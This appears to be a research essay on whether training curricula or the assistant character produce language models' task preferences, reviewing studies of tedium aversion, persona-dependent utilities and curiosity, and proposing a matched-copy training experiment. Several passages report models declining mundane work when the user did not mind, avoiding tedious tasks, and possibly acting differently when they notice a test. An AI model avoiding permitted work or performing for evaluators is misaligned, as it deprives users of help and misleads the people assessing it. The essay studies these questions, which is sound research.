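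The gap between statements and choices matters for the fourth view because a character could shape how a model describes itself without shaping what it does. In 83 percent of Anthropic's automated interviews with Mythos Preview, the model raised the concern that training had made its self-reports unreliable. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the concern Claude Opus 5 expressed most often was also about the integrity of its self-reports. Such remarks may be part of the character too, but they are a good reason to give choices more weight than statements.

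### Twenty models and boring work

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, each model had to choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and complete the one it chose. The longer version always had twice as many items. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

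For each model and kind of task, the researchers fitted a curve to the choices:

P(chooses the shorter version) = σ(*a* + *b* log₂ *T*)

Here *T* is the average length of the shorter version's output in tokens, *a* and *b* are fitted numbers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model's tedium aversion is the average height of the curve over the range of lengths for tedious tasks, minus the same average for creative ones. If a model picks the shorter version 80 percent of the time on tedious tasks and 55 percent on creative ones, its tedium aversion is 0.25.

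Most of the models were tedium-averse, and more capable models tended to be more averse. Wang and colleagues measured capability with a public index that combines many tests, and separated models that always reasoned before answering from those that answered without reasoning. The last column below adds an approximate 95 percent interval, calculated from the correlation and the number of models.

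| How the models ran | Number of models | Correlation between tedium aversion and capability | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasoned first | 9 | 0.83 | 0.37 to 0.96 |
| Answered without reasoning | 9 | 0.58 | −0.14 to 0.90 |

Among the nine models that always reasoned, the more capable ones more often avoided long tedious tasks and more often chose long creative ones. Among the models that answered without reasoning, the more capable ones differed mainly in avoiding tedious tasks more often. Two other models adjusted how much they reasoned.

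The intervals overlap too much to attribute the stronger correlation to reinforcement learning on hard problems. The grouping also reflects how the researchers ran the models, not how developers trained them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, can reason at length, but it is in the second group because they ran it with reasoning turned off.

Another difficulty is that only the tedious tasks have answers a program can check. A model that tries to avoid mistakes would have a reason to pick the shorter tedious list, but no similar reason to pick the shorter creative one. Even if it gets each tedious item right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it is more likely to make a mistake on a longer list.

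| Items in the list | Chance of getting every item right | Learnability of the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

A model trying to avoid mistakes would always choose the shorter list. But more capable models presumably make fewer mistakes, so this motive might be expected to weaken with capability, whereas tedium aversion grew. A model that sought learnable problems would choose 10 items over 5 but 80 over 160. Its preference for the shorter list would increase with length, as would the preference of a model more averse to long chores than to short ones.

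### Questions for leisure, and free time

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models pairs of questions and asked which they would rather answer. They took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgments, and added 20 artificial "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, they let models write freely, then had another model invent a question that could have prompted each result. An essay about fungi, for example, led to a question about what makes fungi so special.

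Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every category of real question. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while ethical judgments and product recommendations ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between the best and worst categories was typically more than 600 Elo points, enough for a model to choose the higher-rated question 97 percent of the time. Models from different companies ranked the categories similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79.

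The leisure questions came from models' own writing, so their popularity partly reflects a preference for familiar material. A model that can write an essay on a topic without prompting will probably find a question about it easy. These models also seldom fail at explaining concepts. Neither result suggests that models prefer problems they solve half the time.

The models' choices of questions also showed preferences that have little to do with challenge. The models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and obscene questions even more strongly. They preferred questions that were well written or had a distressed tone. In a third experiment, with realistic work assignments, they favored professional, scientific and technical jobs over real estate. Wang and colleagues point out that these patterns could come from other features correlated with the labels, which is also a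 problem for Anthropic's difficulty scores.

When Wang and colleagues offered no options, each model wrote 20 pieces on anything it chose. A language model described 84 percent of the 400 pieces as contemplative. Memory was the most common theme, followed by attention. The models seldom chose to write anything instructive, although users mostly ask them for instructive writing.

The models' behavior varied more when they had a terminal, web search and up to ten turns of "free time". Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used more turns and covered more topics in a session.

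Free time is a better test of an information-seeking disposition than the forced choices, because no task makes looking things up useful. Reading astronomy news fits such a disposition better than drawing the Mandelbrot set does, since a model that can write the program already knows roughly what the picture will look like. The weaker models did more exploratory web browsing, while stronger ones tended to prefer mathematical pictures. If training for difficult work had produced a general tendency to seek new information, one might have expected the opposite. However, ten turns give a lasting interest little time to develop, and the suggestion that the model could do "whatever" it liked may have invited a display of personality.

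### The case for the assistant character

The best argument for the fourth view is that developers deliberately give models a personality, and the observed tastes fit that personality well. Anthropic already listed training selected character traits among its methods for Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.5 was its first model for which the constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, was a large part of training. After pretraining Claude Opus 5, Anthropic trained it further with the aim of producing an assistant whose behavior matches the values in that document.

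Mythos Preview appears to have absorbed much of this. In interviews with Eleos, it described its identity as a pattern of values, particularly curiosity, honesty and care. Eleos found that the model's behavior and stated beliefs closely reflected the part of the constitution about Claude's nature. Learning to be a curious character is an obvious reason for a model to choose a question about animal senses over a lookup with a one-word answer.

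Some more direct evidence links character training to what the model writes about itself. Anthropic's researchers investigated why Mythos Preview so often expresses uncertainty about whether it has experiences. They used influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output, and these often identified character training material about that same uncertainty. Models also rated their own circumstances much more positively after improvements to character training, though the researchers do not claim that one caused the other. Neither result concerns choices between tasks, but both make it plausible that deliberate training could have produced the model's stated love of complex work.

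A model's character can affect its choices as well as its statements. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, short descriptions of different personas and had it choose between pairs of tasks. From these choices, they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model picks more often. One persona was a mathematician who would always rather solve one hard problem than write a thousand words of prose. Another was an AI called Aura, which likes introspection and feels diminished by rote work. A third was openly evil, and its utilities correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the ordinary assistant.

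Gemma's choices were almost the same with no persona description as with a prompt telling it to be a helpful assistant. The correlation between the two sets of utilities was 0.975. A deployed model therefore seems to choose as a particular character even when the prompt doesn't assign one.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for the preferences inside the model. They trained a linear probe, a formula of the form

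predicted utility = **w** · **x** + *b*

where **x** is a list of numbers recording the model's internal activity as it finishes reading a task, and **w** and *b* are fitted to the assistant's choices. For tasks outside the probe's training set, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model. The predictions remained accurate for whole topics that the researchers had left out.

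Small changes to a character shifted the probe's scores. In one test, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the person's interests, for example from being fascinated by talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. They measured how far the probe's score for each of 50 tasks shifted. The score for the task that matched the changed interest shifted most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

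The researchers also controlled Gemma's choices by adding the direction **w** to its internal activity while it processed one task and subtracting it while it processed the other. The probability that the model chose a task rose from about 1 to 99 percent as they moved from strongly discouraging it to strongly favoring it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Across six personas, **w** moved the average probability from about 5 to 95 percent, even though the researchers had found it using only the assistant's choices.

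If the probe only predicted what the assistant would like, its correlation with the evil persona's utilities should be about −0.15, but it was +0.24. Different characters thus seem to share some of the internal mechanisms for valuing tasks while applying them to different things. A preference for hard problems could therefore appear or disappear with the character even though the weights stay the same.

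By contrast, a preference that came from a curriculum and lay deeper than any character should show up to some extent in every character. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences common to all personas and found no clear evidence of one. They weren't looking specifically for a preference for difficulty, so they might have missed a weak one. Still, their result is some evidence against a single underlying agent with its own favorite tasks.

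These experiments also have limits. This way of controlling choices did not work on Qwen. Most of the characters came from prompts, whereas developers build a deployed assistant's character into its weights. The evidence on characters built into the weights is mixed. A probe from ordinary Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary model's own preferences did. On Qwen, a probe from the default assistant was essentially useless for predicting the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and vice versa. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep the preferences of different characters more separate.

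### Whether a helpful assistant would avoid tedium

Wang and colleagues accept that much of a model's behavior fits its persona, but they doubt that the persona explains their main result, tedium aversion. Developers train models to be helpful assistants, and users often want an assistant for boring work. An aversion to tedium would conflict with that role, and it is hard to see why a company would deliberately train a model to have it. Wang and colleagues therefore call the aversion emergent, meaning that no training objective obviously explains it, and they make the same argument about the preference for leisure questions.

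This is a good objection to the idea that the preferences follow from helpfulness alone, but a weaker one to the broader claim that they belong to the assistant's character. Helpful people can still dislike dull tasks, and human writing contains plenty of complaints about such tasks. A model that learned from that writing how a capable assistant behaves could easily have learned the dislike too, without any developer intending it.

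The experiment also doesn't show how much the preference conflicts with helpfulness in practice. The prompt told the model to pick one of two tasks, and nothing suggested that anyone needed the longer list sorted. A helpful person who could choose between sorting 40 words and sorting 80 might well choose the 40. The preference would conflict with helpfulness if models did tedious work badly, or avoided it when a user had asked for it.

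Eleos's tests suggest that some preferences appear mainly when the assistant role leaves the model free to act on them. Mythos Preview wrote in a relentlessly cheerful corporate style without protest when instructed to, but it declined many such tasks when told that the user didn't mind whether they got done. It did not decline other mundane tasks in this way. This fits a character whose commitment to being helpful usually outweighs its tastes.

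The agreement between companies' models is harder to explain if deliberate character training is the main cause, as one version of the fourth view holds. Each developer has its own idea of what an assistant should be like, so models from ten providers should differ more than they did. Common sources in human text explain the agreement better, as does developers' tendency to use similar methods. But those methods may include curricula, so the agreement doesn't favor character over curriculum.

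### Why the measurements cannot identify a curriculum effect

The main obstacle is that learnability depends on the model's own pass rate, which nobody measured for the tasks in these experiments. Anthropic's difficulty scores came from a judge, and a problem that a judge rates 8 out of 10 might be routine for one model and far too hard for another.

Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem fall by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra point of difficulty, and it prefers problems strictly by learnability. If the test has equally many problems at every difficulty level from 0 to 10, the correlation between preference and difficulty depends entirely on how capable the model is.

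| Difficulty at which the model solves half the problems | Correlation between preference and judged difficulty |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 0 |
| 8 | +0.82 |

All three models have the same preference for learnable problems. The weakest appears to prefer easy tasks and the strongest to prefer hard ones, because the tasks they can half solve lie at different points on the judge's difficulty scale. A disposition to seek learnable problems would therefore produce the pattern Anthropic observed, in which the correlation between preference and difficulty increases with capability. But the same pattern would appear if more capable models had a stronger preference for substantial tasks, or if models picked the most interesting tasks they could do well. A single correlation cannot distinguish a preference that peaks at half-solvable problems from one that keeps rising with difficulty.

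Comparisons between released models are also hard to interpret because many things change from one model to the next. A newer Claude model is usually more capable than its predecessor and has had different character training and pretraining data. Neither Anthropic nor Wang and colleagues varied the curriculum while holding the rest constant, so even a perfect measurement of what these models prefer would leave several possible causes.

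Wang and colleagues also had no access to base models, which have been pretrained on text but not yet trained as assistants. Comparing these with the finished assistants could show whether a preference was already present after pretraining. It would not separate the effects of the curriculum from those of character training, because developers train both reasoning and character after pretraining. Separating them would require assistants that share a base model and character training but practiced on different selections of problems.

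## What behavior would show an inherited disposition

Researchers could compare the four views directly by training copies of one model that differ only in the problems they practice on, then letting each copy choose which problems to work on next. The table shows what each view predicts the copies would choose.

| View | Choosing among new problems | Spending a turn on information that doesn't help |
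|---|---|---|
| A curriculum leaves no preference | All copies choose alike | All copies spend alike |
| A bonus can teach seeking | A copy picks learnable problems if its bonus rewarded that choice | A copy spends more if its bonus rewarded new information regardless of its use |
| A curriculum leaves other habits | Copies choose alike, but differ in how long they persist and how readily they decline to answer | Copies that practiced on problems with hidden clues may keep searching out of habit |
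| Preferences come from the assistant character | Copies with the same character choose alike, and their choices change if the character does | Spending depends on how curious the character is |

Several of these views could be partly right. If copies trained on different curricula made the same choices, that would fit both the view that curricula leave no preference and the view that character explains the preferences, so an experiment has to vary character as well as curriculum to distinguish them. If only the copies trained on half-solved problems sought out more of them, that would be evidence against both views.

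### How people choose what to learn

Psychologists have run a similar test on people. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues had 382 people play a guessing game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a participant saw a monster from one family, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. After 15 required turns with each family, participants chose which family to play with for another 250 turns. They earned one dollar regardless of how well they did.

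In the easiest family, the monsters varied in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food. In another, they varied in two features but only one mattered, and in a harder one the food depended on both features together. In the last family the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

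| Family | Share of turns, with a learning goal | Share of turns, without a goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one relevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both relevant | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who were trying to learn spent the most time on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. Its pass rate is one half, like that of a coin toss, which gives it the highest learnability score of the four families. A model that sought problems with intermediate pass rates would make the same mistake. The goal of learning still helped overall. Of the 196 people with that goal, 88 mastered all three learnable families, getting at least 13 of 15 guesses right, compared with 52 of the 186 people without it.

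Ten and colleagues then asked what guided the choices. In their model, the value of a family to a participant is

*U* = *w*₁ × accuracy + *w*₂ × learning progress

where accuracy is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family. Learning progress is how much accuracy changed, in either direction, between the first ten and the last nine of those turns. A family with a higher value is more likely to be the participant's next choice. The researchers fitted both weights to each participant and scored the result with a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. The two-part model averaged 492, compared with 693 for random choice. It also beat models with only one of the two parts for more than 70 percent of participants.

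Sensitivity to progress seems to help people avoid hopeless tasks. Among participants whose choices mostly followed learning progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mostly sought low accuracy. But the average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1), and individual weights varied widely. The better fit therefore shows that progress affected many people's choices, but not that most people sought it.

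Later work supports the general idea. Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there (*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*). They also found that, in a study of 102 four-year-olds, children favored activities that were newer to them and offered more progress (*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 2024).

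Researchers still disagree about how to measure learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for counting both gains and losses in performance, as Ten and colleagues did, and call for new experiments to distinguish between the interpretations. Counting both lets a learner notice that it is forgetting something, but it also makes noise look like progress. Ten and colleagues' measure would average about 0.14 for a participant guessing at random.

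### Language models that pick their own goals

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to giving language models the same freedom. It compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which called for two or four ingredients in the right order. The player found out only whether the guess was correct. A surprise test at the end covered all six recipes.

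| Player | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated the previous potion | Correct during play | Correct in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 63% | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game, although the game did not reward correct potions. A model that sought learnable problems would try other potions, since a potion with a known recipe has a pass rate of 1. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step changed little. It still chose easy potions 88 percent of the time and repeated its previous choice 98 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored about as much as people did and learned every recipe in nearly every game.

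Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose easy potions about as often as people did, but for a different reason. Its most frequent choice was always the first potion on the list, which was easy in some versions of the game and hard in others. A model's average can therefore look human because of the order of the options.

Molinaro and colleagues tested finished models, all of which now have successors, and ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They did not train copies of a model in different ways, so their results can't show where a preference came from. Repetition in the game could also have little to do with preference, because a model may treat "correct" as a signal to do the same thing again.

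### A proposed experiment

The proposal is to train six copies of one base model with reinforcement learning, changing only how each copy gets its problems and rewards.

| Copy | Problems | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Drawn at random | 1 for a correct answer |
| Learnability filter | Those it solves about half the time | 1 for a correct answer |
| Mostly easy | Those it solves about 90% of the time | 1 for a correct answer |
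| Answer bonus | Drawn at random | 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus for unusual answers |
| Positive control | Its own pick from each pair | 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus for the learnability of its pick |
| Success control | Its own pick from each pair | 1 for a correct answer |

The main comparison is between the learnability filter and uniform sampling. The copy trained mostly on easy problems tests whether models come to prefer whatever they practiced on. If they do, that copy should favor easy problems. The answer bonus tests whether rewarding unusual answers also leads to unusual choices.

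The two controls check that the test works. The positive control should learn to pick learnable problems, and the success control should learn to pick easy ones. If the test can't tell these two apart, it can't detect a subtler effect of the curriculum. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model toward chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely, which suggests that a positive control would work.

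Other researchers have used matched copies of a model to trace a behavior to its training. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of documents built from the same 1,625 scenarios. The sets differed in the motives they attributed to people who use chatbots. Copies trained on documents about exploitative users later sent less money to strangers in a trust game. The researchers trained three copies per set with different random seeds and repeated the work on a second model, OLMo. In Qwen but not in OLMo, copies trained on exploitative users sent more money to a random device with a record of exploitation than copies trained on helpful users did ($7.20 against $5.40). Because a result can be limited to one model in this way, a test of inherited preferences would also need a second base model.

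Matching the copies is harder when they learn from different problems. Uniform sampling wastes more rollouts, so the copies would learn different amounts in the same number of training steps. At the 44 percent waste that Bay and Yearick calculated for Big-Math, the uniform copy would need about 1.8 times as many groups of rollouts as a copy that wasted none.

Even then the copies might end up with different abilities. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) describes training models on 3,036 coding problems of a single difficulty level. Those trained on medium problems did better on the medium and hard parts of a coding test, while those trained on hard problems fell behind on it. One remedy is to save each copy at regular intervals and compare versions that have the same accuracy and roughly the same number of useful updates. If no such versions exist,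 the researchers could match on each quantity separately and check whether the result holds both times.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that easy training problems strengthen short arithmetic steps, medium ones strengthen procedures such as expanding and substituting, and hard ones strengthen wordy filler. A copy that has learned to write long answers to hard problems might avoid those problems because the answers are long, so the analysis needs to include each copy's answer length on every problem.

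The researchers would then give all the copies the same character training and test them before and after it. If no copy prefers learnable problems before character training and all of them do afterwards, character training is the likely cause. If the copies differ beforehand and the difference disappears afterwards, character training can override an inherited preference.

### Reading a preference from choices

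Each test would offer a copy two problems that no copy has seen, in random order, and ask it to pick one and solve it. Each problem's pass rate has to come from that copy's own attempts. With 32 attempts at a problem the copy solves half the time, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.09, which is small enough to tell 0.5 from 0.9 but not from 0.6.

A standard way to analyze such choices is to fit the log odds of picking problem A, the one listed first:

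log odds = *a* + *b*(*p*_A − *p*_B) + *c*(*L*_A − *L*_B) + controls

Here *L* is learnability, *p*(1 − *p*). The number *a* measures any bias toward the first option, *b* measures preference for success, and *c* measures preference for learnability. The controls are differences in answer length, topic and novelty, which the researchers could measure as the distance between a problem's text and the training problems. If *c* is positive and larger than the size of *b*, the copy's preference peaks at

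*p* = 1/2 + *b*/(2*c*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, a copy's preference peaks at a pass rate of 0.625. The positive control also earns the most at that pass rate if its learnability bonus adds 1 for a problem it solves half the time. A copy with these values would choose a problem it solves half the time over one it solves 90 percent of the time in about 56 percent of trials. A copy that prefers hard problems in general would have a negative *b* and a *c* near zero, so its preference would keep rising as its pass rate fell.

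The test set needs problems from the whole range of pass rates. If the pass rates *p* are spread evenly between only 0.5 and 1, *p* and *p*(1 − *p*) have a correlation of −0.97, and the fit can hardly separate a preference for learnable problems from a dislike of easy ones. The set should also include some problems like the coin toss or the random monsters, where the pass rate is one half and practice can't raise it. A copy that avoids these but picks other half-solved problems is responding to something closer to learning progress than to its pass rate.

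A peak at problems the copy solves about half the time is only suggestive, because those problems may share a topic or style that the controls don't account for. A peak that moves when the copy's ability changes would be stronger evidence. Suppose a copy solves problem X half the time and problem Y 10 percent of the time, and researchers then train it on related problems until it solves X 90 percent of the time and Y 50 percent.

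| What the copy favors | Choice before the extra practice | Choice after it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | X | X |
| Difficulty | Y | Y |
| The topic or wording of X | X | X |
| Learnability | X | Y |

Only a preference for learnability predicts a switch away from X, but boredom with X could cause the same switch. The extra practice should therefore teach the relevant skill without using X. The practice problems should come from the researchers rather than from a curriculum, which could add a preference of its own.

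A further test is to lower the copy's ability. If a strict limit on reasoning reduces the rates from 90 and 50 percent to 50 and 10, a copy that seeks learnable problems should go back to X, provided it knows about the limit and has had a chance to see its effect. Boredom doesn't predict this return. A copy whose curriculum had left it with a fixed liking for, say, geometry would fail both tests, because the preference it inherited from training would not be for learnable problems.

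### How many choices the test needs

Suppose a copy picks the more learnable of two problems 55 percent of the time, when indifference would give 50 percent. The number of independent choices needed to detect this is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 784

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Comparing two copies takes about 1,570 choices from each, because both measurements contain noise. Detecting an effect twice as large would take a quarter as many choices.

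These figures assume that every choice provides new evidence. If the researchers show the same pair ten times, the answers will tend to agree for reasons specific to that pair, such as an appealing diagram. When each pair appears *m* times and the correlation between repeated answers is *r*, the required number of choices grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the test needs about 4,300 choices instead of 784. New pairs are therefore a better use of computing time than repeats. Using one problem in many different pairs also increases the number of choices needed, but by less.

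Training runs vary too, and recording more choices from each copy can't remove that variation. Suppose copies trained identically except for the random seed differ in their preferences with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With three copies per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 3.3 points, even if the researchers measure each copy perfectly. A 5-point effect would be easy to miss. Detecting it reliably would take ten or more copies per method, which is practical with small models but probably not with large ones. This is a good reason to start with models of a few billion parameters and to make the two controls strong enough that their effects are visible in every run.

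A strong bias toward the option in one position, such as the first, also hides small preferences. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B favored whichever of two work assignments came first by odds of 257 to 1. Randomizing the order stops this bias from favoring either kind of problem, but a model that would otherwise choose one kind 55 percent of the time would still choose it only about 50.1 percent of the time. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller biases, averaging about 100 Elo points, which would reduce the 55 percent only to 54.6.

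### Paying for information that doesn't help

A disposition to seek information needs a separate test, because choices between problems can't reveal it. In their review of earlier work, Ten and colleagues note that people and other animals seek information for its own sake, even when they can't use it. To test a model for the same tendency, researchers can give it a task with a limited number of turns and let it use some of them to get information unrelated to the task.

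Suppose a copy has ten turns to repair a program. On any turn it can continue the repair or open one of four pages.

| Page | Use for the repair | What spending a turn on it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The program's error log | High | Instrumental information-seeking |
| The next items in a sequence with a hidden rule | None | Terminal seeking of learnable information |
| The next results in a series of coin tosses | None | Attraction to anything unpredictable |
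| A blank page | None | A habit of opening things |

The comparison between the sequence and the coin tosses matters most. Both give the copy new information, but only the sequence becomes more predictable as the copy reads on. A copy drawn to learnable information should pay for the sequence until it has worked out the rule, then stop. If it spends equally on the last three pages, that would suggest a habit of clicking, which could come from training that never penalized extra searches.

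Spending turns on the sequence has to lower the copy's chance of completing the repair. If the copy succeeds 80 percent of the time with ten turns and 70 percent with eight, spending two of its ten turns on the sequence lowers that chance by 10 points. Increasing this loss shows how strong the tendency is. The copy must also have learned that the pages are useless for its job, since an unexplained sequence might be a clue, and checking it would then be sensible. A clear statement and a few practice rounds should be enough to teach it this.

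The bonus for unusual answers would probably have little effect in this test. A better candidate is another copy that is rewarded for the information its searches gain. This reward should increase the copy's use of the error log. We don't know whether it would also make the copy give something up to get the sequence, and the result would bear directly on the view that bonuses teach seeking.

There is already some evidence that training affects how models respond to unexpected information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where models would come across them, such as in a file in the working folder. Most models ignored them much of the time. In 97.5 percent of its attempts at AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw a command described as returning the full solution, but it used the command in 0.5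 percent of attempts.

Engländer and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of one model on either varied terminal tasks or the narrower AppWorld tasks. The table shows how often each copy found and used the solutions.

| Test | Training | Found the solution | Used it | Used it, of those that found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | Varied | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| Terminal tasks | Narrow | 65.6% | 40.8% | 62% |
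| AppWorld | Varied | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |
| AppWorld | Narrow | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% |

Narrow training lowered use of the solutions in both tests. The last column, calculated from the two before it, suggests that on terminal tasks the narrowly trained copy used fewer solutions mostly because it found fewer. On AppWorld it found more solutions but used fewer, which is better evidence of reduced curiosity. The copies learned by imitating successful attempts rather than through reinforcement learning, and the information was highly useful, so the experiment concerns instrumental seeking at most. A model might also ignore a file labeled as the solution because using it looks like cheating.

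Settings outside the weights also affected behavior. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of solutions on terminal tasks from 11 to 37 percent, and adding a file-editing tool made models less likely to use solutions they had found. All copies in a comparison therefore need the same tools and reasoning effort.

### Other explanations for the same choices

A model can choose hard problems because it overestimates its ability. Suppose a copy overestimates its chance of solving problems by about 20 percentage points. If it prefers problems it expects to solve half the time, it will pick ones it actually solves about 30 percent of the time. Curricula could easily create such errors. The copy trained mostly on easy problems has succeeded at nearly everything in training and may expect to keep succeeding, so it could choose harder problems than the other copies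 even if it has no preference for difficulty.

To check for this, the researchers could ask each copy, in a separate session, how likely it is to solve each problem, then fit its choices to these estimates as well as to the measured rates. They could also state the measured rates in the prompt so that the copy doesn't have to estimate them, but this draws attention to difficulty and may suggest that a particular answer is expected.

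The wording of a prompt can greatly change which tasks a model chooses. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues offered five older models pairs of tasks. The models strongly avoided a task when told that it was probably too difficult and that effort would make no difference, and they chose a task more often when promised $1,000 for it. Calling a problem "challenging" might also make models choose it more or less often, so the test prompts should leave out such labels.

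The researchers could check whether a preference for half-solvable problems is terminal by repeating the test with an instruction to get as many correct answers as possible.

Models' stated preferences can match their choices. When Nahum and colleagues asked models to rate their motivation for single tasks from 0 to 100, the ratings predicted which task the models picked from a pair in a different session. Models rated the tasks they consistently picked about 12 points higher than the alternatives. By contrast, Eleos found a weak link between stated preferences and choices for Mythos Preview. The models' ratings of interest, challenge and value also tended to rise and fall together, so a model may call a task challenging because it rates the task favorably overall. The proposed experiment could collect such ratings, but they shouldn't replace choices.

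Models may also notice that they are being tested and act like a curious assistant. Wang and colleagues think this is less worrying for forced choices than for most evaluations, because the model has to do the task it picks and it isn't obvious which answer would look good. This argument is less convincing when the choice is between a hard problem and an easy one, since a model could reasonably guess that a capable assistant should pick the hard one. Comparing copies offers some protection, because such acting should affect all of them about equally unless their training made some better at recognizing tests.

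Researchers could also hide the choice inside ordinary work. They might give a copy twelve bug reports and ask it to fix any five, without mentioning preferences. If the learnability-filter copy still picks bugs it can fix about half the time, and picks different ones after it becomes a better programmer, its choices would be hard to explain as a performance for the experimenter.

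## What such a disposition would mean for autonomy and goal formation

A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, so it doesn't become more capable by attempting problems of the right difficulty, as a person would. If experiments did find that curricula leave models with a preference for problems they can solve about half the time, that preference might no longer serve any purpose after training. It could still change how models work, especially when they have some freedom to decide what to do.

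### Learning with fixed weights

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress on a goal *g* as the improvement that further training would bring:

progress(*g*) = *p*ₜ₊ₖ(*g*) − *p*ₜ(*g*)

Here *p*ₜ(*g*) is the policy's chance of achieving the goal after *t* training episodes, and *k* is the number of extra episodes. Once training stops, the chances after *t* and *t* + *k* episodes are equal, so progress is zero for every goal. A problem that the model solves half the time still has the highest possible learnability, but practicing it no longer improves the weights.

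The model can still learn within a conversation. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that a policy responds to the whole history of an interaction, so a fixed policy can behave differently as that history grows. For example, a model that has seen a library's error messages early in a conversation may use the library better later.

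Suppose a model has *N* attempts left in a conversation and solves each assigned problem half the time. It can spend the first attempt on a practice problem that doesn't count, which raises its chance on every later problem to 0.6. Practice is worthwhile if

0.6(*N* − 1) > 0.5*N*

which is true when *N* is greater than 6. On the last attempt, practice is worth nothing. A model that sought learnable problems for their usefulness should therefore do so early in long conversations and stop near the end. If the preference is just as strong on the final turn, it is terminal.

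Memory would make a preference for learnable problems more useful. A model that keeps notes between conversations could reuse a technique it worked out in an earlier one, if the notes described it. Developers might also train a later version on records of the model's attempts, which would benefit that version.

A curriculum-trained model's preference for learnable problems may never have had a function to lose, because the policy didn't choose its problems in training.

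### Whether a disposition is a desire

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is action-based. On this theory, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some. She may also feel good about tea or keep thinking about it, but these are side effects of the desire. Versions of the theory usually add that beliefs guide the action, so Nora will try another cupboard if the first is empty. By that standard, a model that opens web pages out of habit desires information only if it would try another route, such as asking the user, when it had no web access.

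The philosopher Timothy Schroeder denies that something is a desire because it motivates action. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire*, his argument equates two senses of "reward". In ordinary speech, to reward people is to give them something they desire. In learning theory, a reward is what reinforces behavior. If these are the same, reinforcement learning theory can also show what desire is.

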